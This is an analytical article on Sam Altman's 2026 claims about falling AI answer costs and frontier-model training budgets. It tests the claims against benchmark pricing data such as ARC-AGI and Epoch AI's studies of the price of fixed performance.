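# Sam Altman's February 2026 claims about the cost of AI answers and of frontier models

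## What Altman said in New Delhi

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In February 2026 he travelled to New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, which ran from 16 to 20 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman To Interact With IIT Delhi Students* (2026). While there, he said that the cost of getting an answer from an AI model had fallen more than 1,000-fold in 14 months, and that OpenAI would push prices down much further. He also said that nobody could build a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best available at the time, for $10 million.

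Most of the apparent conflict between Altman's two statements disappears if the cost of making a model is separated from the cost of running it. Answers can become a thousand times cheaper while the model that produces them still costs more than $10 million to make. The exact wording also matters, because Altman has phrased both the 1,000-fold claim and the $10 million remark differently on different occasions.

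### The vocabulary

The models Altman was talking about are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Developers set those numbers by *training*, which means running the model on a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the output improves. Altman described the process at an infrastructure conference in Washington in March 2026, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He said that a huge number of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, work through the data for weeks or months and produce "a file of numbers that you can then pose a question to". At OpenAI's new data centre in Abilene, Texas, he said, one researcher starts a training run by typing a command and pressing enter, and the whole site begins a single computation.

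Using the model to answer the question is called *inference*. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, even if nobody ever does. Inference adds a cost each time the model is used.

Altman likes to explain the difference by comparing models with people. He told the Washington audience that a person spends about 22 years learning before answering a physics question in a second, so it is unfair to compare a model's training with that one second. He had made the same argument about electricity in New Delhi, where he said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that industry figures and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison. The accounting rule behind it, that training should be compared with training and answers with answers,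 is sound whether or not the comparison is a good defence of data centres, and the rule also applies to money.

Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) describes *tokens* as the units in which AI systems process input and generate responses. They are chunks of text, often shorter than a word, and providers charge for them. Altman expects every model provider's business to "look like selling tokens", with tokens costing more when they come from a bigger model or when the model does more reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI said its interfaces for software developers handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

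A *reasoning model* works through a problem by generating many intermediate tokens before it answers. This helps on hard questions but makes each answer more expensive. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1.

Finally, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, which comes up often, is a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that o3, a successor to o1, could score 75% on it at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Such a figure gives "the cost of an answer" a definite meaning because both the questions and the standard of the answers are fixed.

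### A thousandfold in 14 months

The New Delhi version of this claim, that the cost of getting an answer from a model had fallen more than 1,000-fold in 14 months, appears to be on record only in paraphrase. The paraphrase doesn't specify a model or task. One clue is that 14 months before February 2026 is December 2024, when OpenAI fully released o1 after a preview in September.

Less than three weeks after the New Delhi summit, Altman repeated the claim at greater length, and this time there is a transcript. He was speaking at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington on 11 March 2026 (date from Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Asked whether the industry could find enough electricity, Altman said he was confident in the long run but was meanwhile "hoping for a miracle" in how much models could do per watt. He said people cite "whatever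 amazing statistic they like" about efficiency, then gave his own. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (printed as "01" in the transcript), had come out 16 months earlier, and he said that getting "the same answer to a hard problem" from its latest model, GPT-5.4, cost about 1,000 times less.

He questioned the dates almost immediately, saying "Maybe it was a little bit longer," but he still placed the fall between o1 and the present.

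The doubt was reasonable. The 14 months of February and the 16 months of March cannot both run from the same day, since so little time passed between the two statements. Counting from o1's full release in December 2024 gives about 15 months to the Washington talk, and counting from the September preview gives 18. This may look like quibbling, but a fall this steep is very sensitive to the period over which one spreads it. A thousandfold fall over *n* months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 1,000 raised to the power 12/*n*:

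| Period for the 1,000-fold fall | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|
| 14 months | about 370-fold |
| 16 months | about 180-fold |
| 18 months | 100-fold |

So a few months' uncertainty about the starting point changes the implied yearly rate by a factor of nearly four. Even the slowest of these rates is ten times the tenfold-a-year rate that Altman gave in 2025 as the general trend.

Some accounts place the restatement in April. They seem to be based on a post on X, which gentic.news' *Sam Altman* (2026) dates to 19 April. That article is labelled "AI-generated", and its figures (o1, GPT-5.4, 1,000 times, 16 months) are the ones Altman gave in Washington more than five weeks earlier. The March transcript is the better source, and it also includes his hesitation over the timeline, which the April article omits.

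The Washington wording improves on the New Delhi paraphrase because "the same answer" holds quality constant. Without that condition the claim would be nearly empty, since a provider can always make answers cheaper by offering a worse model. Altman did not say what the hard problem was, or whether he meant one problem or a whole class of them. A problem on which o1 had to write an exceptionally long chain of reasoning would show a much bigger saving than a typical request. He also did not say whether he meant the customer's bill or OpenAI's own expense in producing the tokens. And he answered a question about power with a figure about cost, which can fall for reasons that save no electricity, such as cheaper chips. His account is good evidence that OpenAI has seen at least one very large fall in cost, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI in general is getting cheaper, as his own aside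 about favourite statistics suggests.

### The forecast about prices

Altman made his forecast at a round table with journalists, in which the newspaper Mint took part. Mint's report of 20 February, *India set to benefit as AI costs plunge* (Das, 2026), quotes him as saying he was optimistic that OpenAI would "drive prices down more than anyone thinks is possible or reasonable or likely". He added that AI could become cheaper for India to use at scale and that OpenAI was working towards this.

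Altman's audience partly explains his emphasis on low prices, because many of ChatGPT's users in India are students. In his summit speech, reported on 19 February by Padmanabhan (2026) in *‘India well positioned to lead and shape AI’, says Sam Altman*, he said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week and that more than a third of them were students. India was also the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He told reporters the same day that India might by now be OpenAI's fastest-growing market overall (IANS, *India’s AI opportunity is amazing*, 2026).

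The statement is hard to test as a prediction, though. It contains no figure or date, and nobody could check a standard like "more than anyone thinks is possible." It also concerns prices, which a seller chooses, while the 1,000-fold claim concerned cost. Prices can move differently from costs for a while, because a provider may cut prices below its costs to win customers, or keep the savings when its costs fall. Altman's statement to the journalists was closer to a declaration of intent by the person who sets the prices than to an estimate of where the market would go.

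In Washington, Altman was more specific about what could keep AI from becoming cheap. He wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", a slogan from the energy industry that he conceded "didn't quite work" there. But he said OpenAI was always short of computing capacity, and if supply failed to keep up with demand, either the company would have nothing to sell or "the price gets really high" and access would go to the rich. His optimistic forecast in New Delhi therefore depends on the industry building enough data centres, an assumption he spelled out only later.

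### The $10 million remark

The background to this claim goes back to June 2023, when Altman spoke with Satyan Gajwani, the vice chairman of Times Internet, at an Economic Times event in Delhi and took questions from the audience. According to Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT*, Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google in India, asked whether there were "spaces" in which an Indian startup could build foundational AI models, which are general-purpose models that others build products on. He asked where a team with "three super-smart engineers, having not 100, but USD 10 million each" could make something substantial.

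"It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman replied.

Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit* recalls that the answer caused an outcry in India. The reaction is understandable, but Anandan had asked where a small team might find room, and Altman instead addressed whether such a team could beat OpenAI at its own work. Retellings have since shortened the exchange to a flat statement that India could not build a model for $10 million. Even that sum is unclear, since "10 million each" could mean $30 million for three engineers. Altman soon said that people had taken him out of context, a complaint that already appears in the Analytics Drift headline.

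When Altman returned in February 2025, R. Sukumar, the editor of the Hindustan Times, asked whether he had changed his mind about India making its own frontier model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Like The Wheel, Fire, Industrial Revolution, Farm Revolution* (2025), Altman said he had made the remark in "a different context", at a time "when frontier models were super expensive to do".

Outlook Business' *Sam Altman In India* reports that on 5 February, during the same visit, he shared a stage in Delhi with Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology. Business Today's *AI Cost Revolution* (2025) summarises his position then, which was that staying at the cutting edge remained expensive and the cost of developing the best models was rising exponentially. This is nearly the opposite of what the preceding account suggests on its own, that frontier models had since become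 affordable. But the position of everybody behind the leaders had changed. The trade publication Storyboard18 quotes him on "incredible progress with distillation", the technique of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and on how much the field had learned about small models. Small reasoning models were within reach, he said, though "it's not cheap". He was speaking just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reported results comparable to those of Western models at a fraction of the cost, setting off an argument over whether a good language model needed billions of dollars.

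On 20 February 2026, Altman gave a narrower and more defensible version of his earlier claim at Express Adda, an hour-long interview in New Delhi hosted by Anant Goenka of The Indian Express. According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), he said he had been talking about frontier models, not AI development in general, and that frontier models had only become more expensive since. He called India's narrower, specialised models "incredible" and said an Indian company with enough funding could certainly build frontier models.

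With that last concession, the remark is no longer about Indian engineers, whom many Indians thought Altman was judging in 2023. The obstacle in the 2026 version is the budget, which would stop a team in California too. Padmanabhan presents the summit speech, in which Altman called India well placed to lead in AI, as a sharp turn from "totally hopeless". That is a fair description of the tone, but Altman's position changed less than it seems, since his original answer was about competing with OpenAI and he still thinks $10 million is not enough to do that. In between, he told the Hindustan Times that high cost was a feature of an earlier time, which does not fit his 2026 position.

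### Running a model and making one

The 1,000-fold claim and the price forecast are about inference, the cost of using an existing model. The $10 million remark is about training, or more broadly about everything a developer must spend before there is a model to use. One cost can fall while the other rises, and OpenAI describes both trends in its public account of its business. Each new generation of data centres goes into training more capable models, while better algorithms and hardware reduce the cost of serving each token. A developer that sells tokens must eventually recover the cost of training from them, which is one reason the price of an answer need not follow the cost of computing it.

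The claims also use different standards. The one about "the same answer to a hard problem" concerns the cost of matching a fixed level of performance, what o1 could do in late 2024, while the frontier moves as models improve. Altman relied on this difference when the Washington interviewer asked him about China. He said the United States led in the most capable models and China led in the cheapest inference for models two generations older. If someone trained a model as good as o1 for $10 million tomorrow, Altman's remark about frontier models would still hold, because o1 is no longer near the frontier.

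## What the cost of an answer is made of

When Altman says that answers have become 1,000 times cheaper, he could be referring to any of four costs. The *list price* is what a provider publicly charges per million tokens. The *cost per answer* also depends on how many tokens the model uses. The *cost per correct answer*, which matters to customers who need a right answer, includes the failed attempts. The *serving cost* is what the provider spends to produce the tokens. Any of these can fall while another rises or stays the same, so a ratio like 1,000 means little unless we know which cost it refers to.

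### From the price list to the bill

Providers set separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship at the time of the New Delhi summit. It cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bill for one answer is

cost per answer = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

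With reasoning models, output usually makes up most of the cost, because providers charge for the intermediate tokens as output even if the user never sees them. If GPT-5.2 reads a 1,000-token question and writes 10,000 tokens in response, the answer costs about 14 cents, of which the question accounts for less than a fifth of a cent.

So two models with similar list prices can produce very different bills. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the same suite of tests on many models and records the cost of each run. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the cost as $892 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,304 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, although their list prices were similar and Gemini scored higher. The cost also depends on the questions. GPT-5.2 at the same setting had cost $1,294 on an earlier version of the suite.

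Bills can rise while list prices fall. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest prices available at the time. Prices per token generally fell over that period, but the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length.

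### Paying for correct answers

A cheap answer that is wrong isn't worth much. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed measuring what a customer should expect to spend to get one correct solution to a given problem:

expected cost per correct answer = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The division works because a model that succeeds with probability *R* on each attempt needs an average of 1/*R* attempts to succeed once, if the attempts are independent. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs 50 cents per correct answer. One that costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten is cheaper, at about 33 cents per correct answer.

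Erol and colleagues estimated each model's success rate by running it on the same problem several times with the same prompt and settings. They calculated the cost per attempt by multiplying the average number of tokens by the list price and adding any extra charges. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost per correct answer, which is logical but makes averages useless. So they allowed a paid human expert to take over wherever that was cheaper, and assumed that the expert would almost always be right.

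In their results, the ranking of models depends heavily on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, a correct answer from o1 cost about 2 cents, roughly 350 times as much as one from GPT-4o mini, a small model with a low list price. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1 brought the average cost down to $2.85 a problem. With GPT-4o mini, the average was $14.67, presumably because the model failed so often that the human expert had to do most of the work.

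One has to do the division separately for each problem, because a benchmark score of 50% could mean that a model solves every problem half the time, or that it always solves half the problems and never the others. Retrying helps only in the first case. Dividing the total bill by the number of problems solved is still informative, but it gives the average spent per success, not the cost of solving a particular problem.

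The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued that "the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome", in which she included time, retries, oversight and errors. These can greatly limit the savings from a cheaper model. Suppose a person paid $30 an hour spends one minute checking each answer, which adds 50 cents. If the cost of generating an answer falls from $1.20 to a thousandth of that, the cost of a checked answer falls only from $1.70 to about 50 cents, a factor of 3.4.

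### What the provider spends

The serving cost per token is roughly what the provider pays to run its machines for an hour, including chips, buildings and electricity, divided by the number of tokens they produce in that time. For example, a hypothetical server that costs $30 an hour and produces 10 million tokens an hour has a serving cost of $3 per million tokens. If engineers double its output, that cost halves.

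In OpenAI's announcements from the summer of 2026, serving costs and list prices fell by different amounts. Friar reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped optimise the software that serves OpenAI's models, which cut serving costs by 20%. The day before her report, OpenAI had cut the list price of another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%.

List prices are public, but outsiders have to estimate serving costs, and the estimates change. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho studied the economics of GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable*, and in March 2026 they raised their estimate of its inference costs after receiving new information.

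In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) noted that DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concluded that reasoning models were priced high because of market power and not the cost of running them, since no company could profitably charge as little as DeepSeek if they were expensive to run. That may well be true of o1, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because R1 and o1 are different models and DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers. Du also compared input prices, while most of the expense of reasoning is in the output.

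### From o1 to GPT-5.2

In Washington, Altman named o1 as his starting point, so one can check how much of a 1,000-fold fall could come from changes in list prices. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1. If o1 used 20,000 output tokens on a hard problem, most of them for reasoning, the answer would have cost $1.20, excluding the small charge for reading the question.

A thousandth of that is $0.0012. At GPT-5.2's price of $14 per million output tokens, this buys about 86 tokens, or roughly 65 English words. GPT-5.2 would have to fit both its reasoning and its answer into that length.

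The figure of 20,000 tokens is an example, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The output price fell by a factor of about 4.3 (60/14), so GPT-5.2 would have to use about 1/233 as many output tokens as o1, however many o1 used. Including the cost of the question makes the target harder to reach. Reading a 500-token problem with GPT-5.2 costs about $0.0009, which is nearly three-quarters of the allowance and leaves enough for about two dozen tokens of output.

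The flagship's list price therefore can't account for a 1,000-fold fall by itself. If Altman's figure is right, most of the fall came from something else.

### Where the rest of the fall could come from

Some of the reduction could come from shorter reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes that model as the company's most token-efficient reasoning model so far and says it used significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.2 to solve problems. The software around a model can help as well. Friar reported that, with better handling of earlier reasoning and context, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. If the score is treated as a rough success rate and only output is counted, the cost per success fell about 17-fold with the same model and prices. That is still far from 233-fold. A reduction that big is believable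 for the occasional problem on which o1 tried dozens of dead ends, but much less so for hard problems in general.

Altman's claim is more plausible when the success rate is included. Suppose that o1 solved the example problem in only one attempt out of 20, so that a correct answer cost $24. If GPT-5.2 solves it 19 times out of 20, it can use about 1,600 output tokens per attempt, an ordinary length for a response, and still deliver a correct answer for a thousandth of the old cost. A 1,000-fold fall at list prices is therefore quite possible for a problem at the edge of o1's ability, and Altman was speaking of "a hard problem". But such a case is weak evidence about the many problems that o1 already solved reliably.

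Altman could also have meant the cheapest later model that solves the problem. Du's data include Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 per million input tokens, 150 times less than o1. If the output prices differ by the same ratio, a sevenfold cut in tokens is enough to complete the 1,000-fold fall. But a problem that needed 20,000 tokens of reasoning from o1 may be too hard for Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI had a more plausible candidate by the end of July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens, a fiftieth of o1's price, but that was five months after the New Delhi summit. Altman also named GPT-5.4 as the end point in the Washington version of the claim, rather than a cheaper model, which counts against this reading.

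He may instead have meant OpenAI's serving cost. In the talk that Rev transcribed, he partly credited the improvement to power engineers, data-centre designers and the engineers who write kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. Their work reduces OpenAI's expenses directly, but customers save money only if OpenAI lowers its prices. This reading also requires a big fall in the number of tokens per answer. If OpenAI sold o1's tokens at cost and GPT-5.2 needed just as many, a 1,000-fold fall would mean that OpenAI spent 6 cents to produce tokens it sold for $14. If Du is right that o1 had a large profit margin, OpenAI would have spent even less than 6 cents. Margins that wide seem unlikely in a market with several strong competitors. The implied margin would be smaller if OpenAI was losing money on every o1 answer, which is possible, but outsiders can't check it.

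### The $4,560 puzzle

A fall of hundreds of times is easiest to find if the starting cost was extravagant, as it was in a well-documented test of OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles that it runs, and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At the more expensive of two settings, the model produced 1,024 samples for every puzzle. It used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, about 57 million each, and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize now puts the cost at $4,560 a puzzle.

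A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, scored 90.5% on the same benchmark at $11.65 a puzzle. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* describes this as a roughly 390-fold drop in cost. The cost per solved puzzle, which accounts for the slightly higher score, fell about 405-fold.

That is very close to Altman's number. The 14-month version of his claim implies a fall of about 370-fold a year, whereas Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a fixed benchmark score usually falls 13-fold a year. The dates also fit, since ARC Prize presented the o3 results alongside Altman on 20 December 2024, 14 months before the New Delhi summit ended. The o3 results could explain the February claim, but this is a guess, and in March he named o1 as the baseline, not o3.

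The 390-fold figure also depends on a price that OpenAI never charged for this model. The preview wasn't on sale, and OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version. ARC Prize therefore had to borrow a price from another product. In March 2025 it used the prices of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about $3,000 a puzzle. The number of tokens is the same in every case, but the size of the fall is not:

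| Basis for the o3 preview's cost | Cost per puzzle | Fall to GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by Gundlach and colleagues | about $3,000 | about 260-fold |
| o3-pro's price, $80 per million tokens | $4,560 | about 390-fold |
| o1-pro's input price, $150 per million tokens | $8,550 | about 730-fold |

The o1-pro row is a minimum, because o1-pro's output tokens cost more than its input tokens.

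The choice of setting matters even more. With six samples per puzzle instead of 1,024, the o3 preview scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle, again using o3-pro's price. The extra samples solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 and added about $453,000 to the cost, or around $38,000 for each additional success. This fits Erol and colleagues' more general finding that asking a model repeatedly and taking the majority answer rarely justified the extra cost.

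The fall is much smaller when measured from the cheaper setting, which cost $26 a puzzle. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025 at $0.493 a puzzle. That is about a 53-fold fall in eleven months. The same post gives the preview's cost as $200 a puzzle, which would make the fall about 400-fold.

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve these tasks, less than either the $4,560 or the $11.65 in the 390-fold fall. A customer who could hire a reliable person would therefore have had no reason to use either model. Erol and colleagues use the term "frontier cost-of-pass" for the lowest expected cost of a correct answer from any available source, human or machine. If people reliably solved the puzzles, GPT-5.2 Pro's result did not lower this cost. Gemini 3 Pro's result did, at about 66 cents per solved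 puzzle, even though the fall from its baseline was far smaller.

### What Altman's figure leaves open

OpenAI's leaders have not settled on one notion of cost either. On 4 March 2026, a week before Altman spoke in Washington, the company's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in Barcelona that the cost of running a state-of-the-art model had fallen 100-fold in 18 months while quality had improved by 50%. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026) follows this with GPT-4's price of $60 per million output tokens, so Taylor may have had list prices in mind. His figure works out to about 22-fold a year, compared with about 180-fold for Altman's Washington version. Both claims could be true, since the two men may have been comparing different costs for different models.

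The ARC-AGI comparison has many faults, but others can find them because ARC Prize published the benchmark, the number of samples, the tokens, the scores and the price per token. Altman gave only two model names and a ratio. He did not specify the problem, the kind of cost, how much reasoning he allowed each model or how often each one succeeded. If o1 and GPT-5.2 both solve a problem reliably with the same number of output tokens, the cost at list prices falls only about fourfold.

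## How fast the price of fixed performance has fallen

One problem can get a thousand times cheaper to solve while another gets only four times cheaper, so single cases can't show what is typical. Researchers instead fix a level of performance and record the lowest price at which anyone sells it as new models come out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has done this twice, in March 2025 and September 2026. In the second study, the price fell by an average of about 13-fold a year, compared with about 370-fold a year implied by the New Delhi version of Altman's claim.

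### How the measurement works

The researcher picks a benchmark and a score, then, for each date, finds the cheapest available model that scores at least that well. Most new models drop out because they are too weak or more expensive than something already on sale. The prices of the rest form a series of record lows.

The table shows one such series from Epoch's first study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). The performance level is 33%, which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, the doctorate-level science exam. That isn't much better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

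| Model | Release or price date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

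Each price is a weighted average of the list prices for input and output. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Weighting input three times as heavily as output gives $37.50 per million tokens.

The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, which is 27-fold a year at a constant rate. Adamczewski instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the prices, which assumes a constant percentage fall, and got 40-fold a year. This rate is higher because the fitted line starts at $53, above the price of GPT-4, and ends at 8 cents, below the price of Phi 4.

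The price fell about 115-fold in the six months from November 2023 to May 2024 and then barely moved for seven months, so neither rate describes what a customer would have seen. A yearly rate averages out such steps, so it can depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

The method also assumes that customers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Few companies do, because they would have to test everything again. These price falls were available on the market, but a customer who stays with one model for a year may save almost nothing.

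### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Adamczewski applied the method to six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' votes on which chatbot gave the better reply. The price of fixed performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level. Altman's 370-fold figure looks unremarkable against that range alone.

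But the upper end of the range is based on little data. Judging from the fitted prices that Epoch AI published, the slowest rates are for performance levels that GPT-3.5 Turbo set in 2023, which Epoch could follow for well over a year. The 900-fold rate appears to be for the level that GPT-4o set in May 2024, a score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. That series has only four models and covers seven months, during which the price fell about 63-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. The 900-fold rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for a full year. The largest fall that Epoch observed in any series was about 860-fold, from GPT-3's $60 to 7 cents for the same score on a general-knowledge exam, and it took almost three years. Adamczewski warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not persist.

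The GPT-4o series also ends with Phi 4, which raises a common objection to the whole method. A developer can tune a small, cheap model to do well on well-known tests without making it equally good at other things. Such a model would reach the required score without being a real substitute for the expensive model it displaces, and the measured price of "the same performance" would fall too quickly.

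We can't tell from the data whether Microsoft did this with Phi 4, but the estimated rate of decline depends heavily on including that model. From GPT-4o to Phi 4, the first and last prices imply a fall of about 1,160-fold a year. Without Phi 4, the cheapest qualifying model is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 18 cents in February 2025 and scored 62%. The rate is then about 160-fold a year, roughly one-seventh as high.

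The same problem can also arise more innocently. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a model's score can easily be a few points too high by luck. Someone who searches dozens of cheap models for the first to reach the target score will tend to find one whose score was inflated by luck.

Epoch's first study was also limited by measuring the price per token at equal performance, as Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) shows. That was reasonable when most models answered in a few hundred tokens, but the limitation matters more now because reasoning models can use many times as many.

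### The 2026 study

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, fixed that problem by measuring the cost of answering a benchmark question. This cost reflects the number of tokens used, so a low list price doesn't make a model look cheap if it reasons at great length. The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, with data going back to 2023.

The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold fall over a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 7.9% of the starting price). It fell more slowly for game-like puzzles, by 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), and faster for mathematics, by 50–52% (16- to 19-fold). So the differences between subjects are modest when each rate comes from several years of data, and far smaller than the hundredfold spread in the first study.

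How fast the price of a level of performance falls depends more on how long ago a model first reached that level than on the subject. The price falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when the level is first reached, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. In their summary of the study, Roodman and Bye suggest that a company that reaches a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

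This pattern supports Altman's claim. o1 was a new kind of model at the end of 2024, and the price of solving problems that only o1 could solve was just starting to fall, which is when prices fall fastest. Judging his claim only by the 13-fold average would be unfair, because that average includes levels of performance that had been on sale for years.

The declines behind these averages were sometimes abrupt. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A measurement in early 2026 would have shown almost no decline in the cost of this kind of reasoning.

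Roodman and Bye also estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These comparisons are less secure than the AI figures because the series cover very different periods. TechSpot notes that the one for computing stops in 2001. The AI series is also very short. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, but that extends it to only five years.

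*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, calculates a somewhat faster rate. Using the cost per task that Artificial Analysis records when it tests models, it found that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The two results are compatible if costs have fallen faster recently than they did in 2023 and 2024, as CatalystNeuro argues.

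All of these studies use what customers pay. If a provider sells tokens at a loss, the loss shows up as progress.

### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

The 2026 study's most widely repeated result is a 725-fold fall in the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. According to Roodman and Bye, a model could achieve that score in January 2025 at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. These rounded costs give a 750-fold fall, so the 725 figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.

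This example supports Altman by showing that so large a fall in price is possible, but it isn't typical. The price of a typical level of performance falls 13-fold a year, or about 47-fold in 18 months. The price in the example fell some 15 times further over 18 months. That is about 81-fold a year, close to the 75-fold rate for levels that models have only just reached.

There is also some doubt about where the example starts. Roodman and Bye say the first model was o3, released on 31 January 2025, and Tabarrok (2026) repeats this in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But the model OpenAI released that day was o3-mini, which is smaller and cheaper. Epoch AI's own table of release dates lists o3 under 16 April 2025.

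The date therefore suggests o3-mini, but the cost fits o3 better. At o3-mini's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents buys about 68,000 tokens, which is a lot of reasoning for one multiple-choice question. At o3's launch price of $40 per million, it buys 7,500. If the model was o3 and the period should start in April, the same fall took about fifteen and a half months, and the yearly rate doubles to roughly 167-fold. Mislabelling one model can change a single example that much, though it would hardly affect an average over five benchmarks.

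The end of the example is also odd. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.0004 bought at most 67 output tokens. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. After the cut, $0.0004 bought up to 333 output tokens. The cut also came one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025, which fits "just under 18 months".

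So the example probably uses the reduced price. In that case, one announcement accounts for a factor of five in the 725-fold fall, and a customer who ran the same test three weeks earlier would have measured a fall of about 145-fold. The reduced price was also promotional. In a September post about an AI price war, Willison noted that OpenAI had scheduled a 25% increase for November. The saving was still real, since customers could buy at the lower price, and OpenAI had by then released a successor at about half that price.

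Altman could not have known any of this in February 2026, because GPT-5.6 Luna did not yet exist. The best example known from before his speech is the price drop of about 400-fold on the ARC-AGI puzzles, though there are problems with the starting price.

### Cheap models and flagships

Providers' price lists alone show a much slower decline. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three tiers and fitted a separate exponential curve to each tier. Each curve's half-life is the time the price takes to halve.

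| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold |

Time explains only about 3% of the variation in flagship prices, so the fitted half-life of 3.59 years means very little. New flagships sometimes cost far more than their predecessors. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, roughly 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Reasoning models had also arrived at a premium. Du puts their price at 31.5 times that of other models, but this is the mean of four quarterly ratios running from 0.5 to 83, so it is better to treat it as a sign that the premium was unstable.

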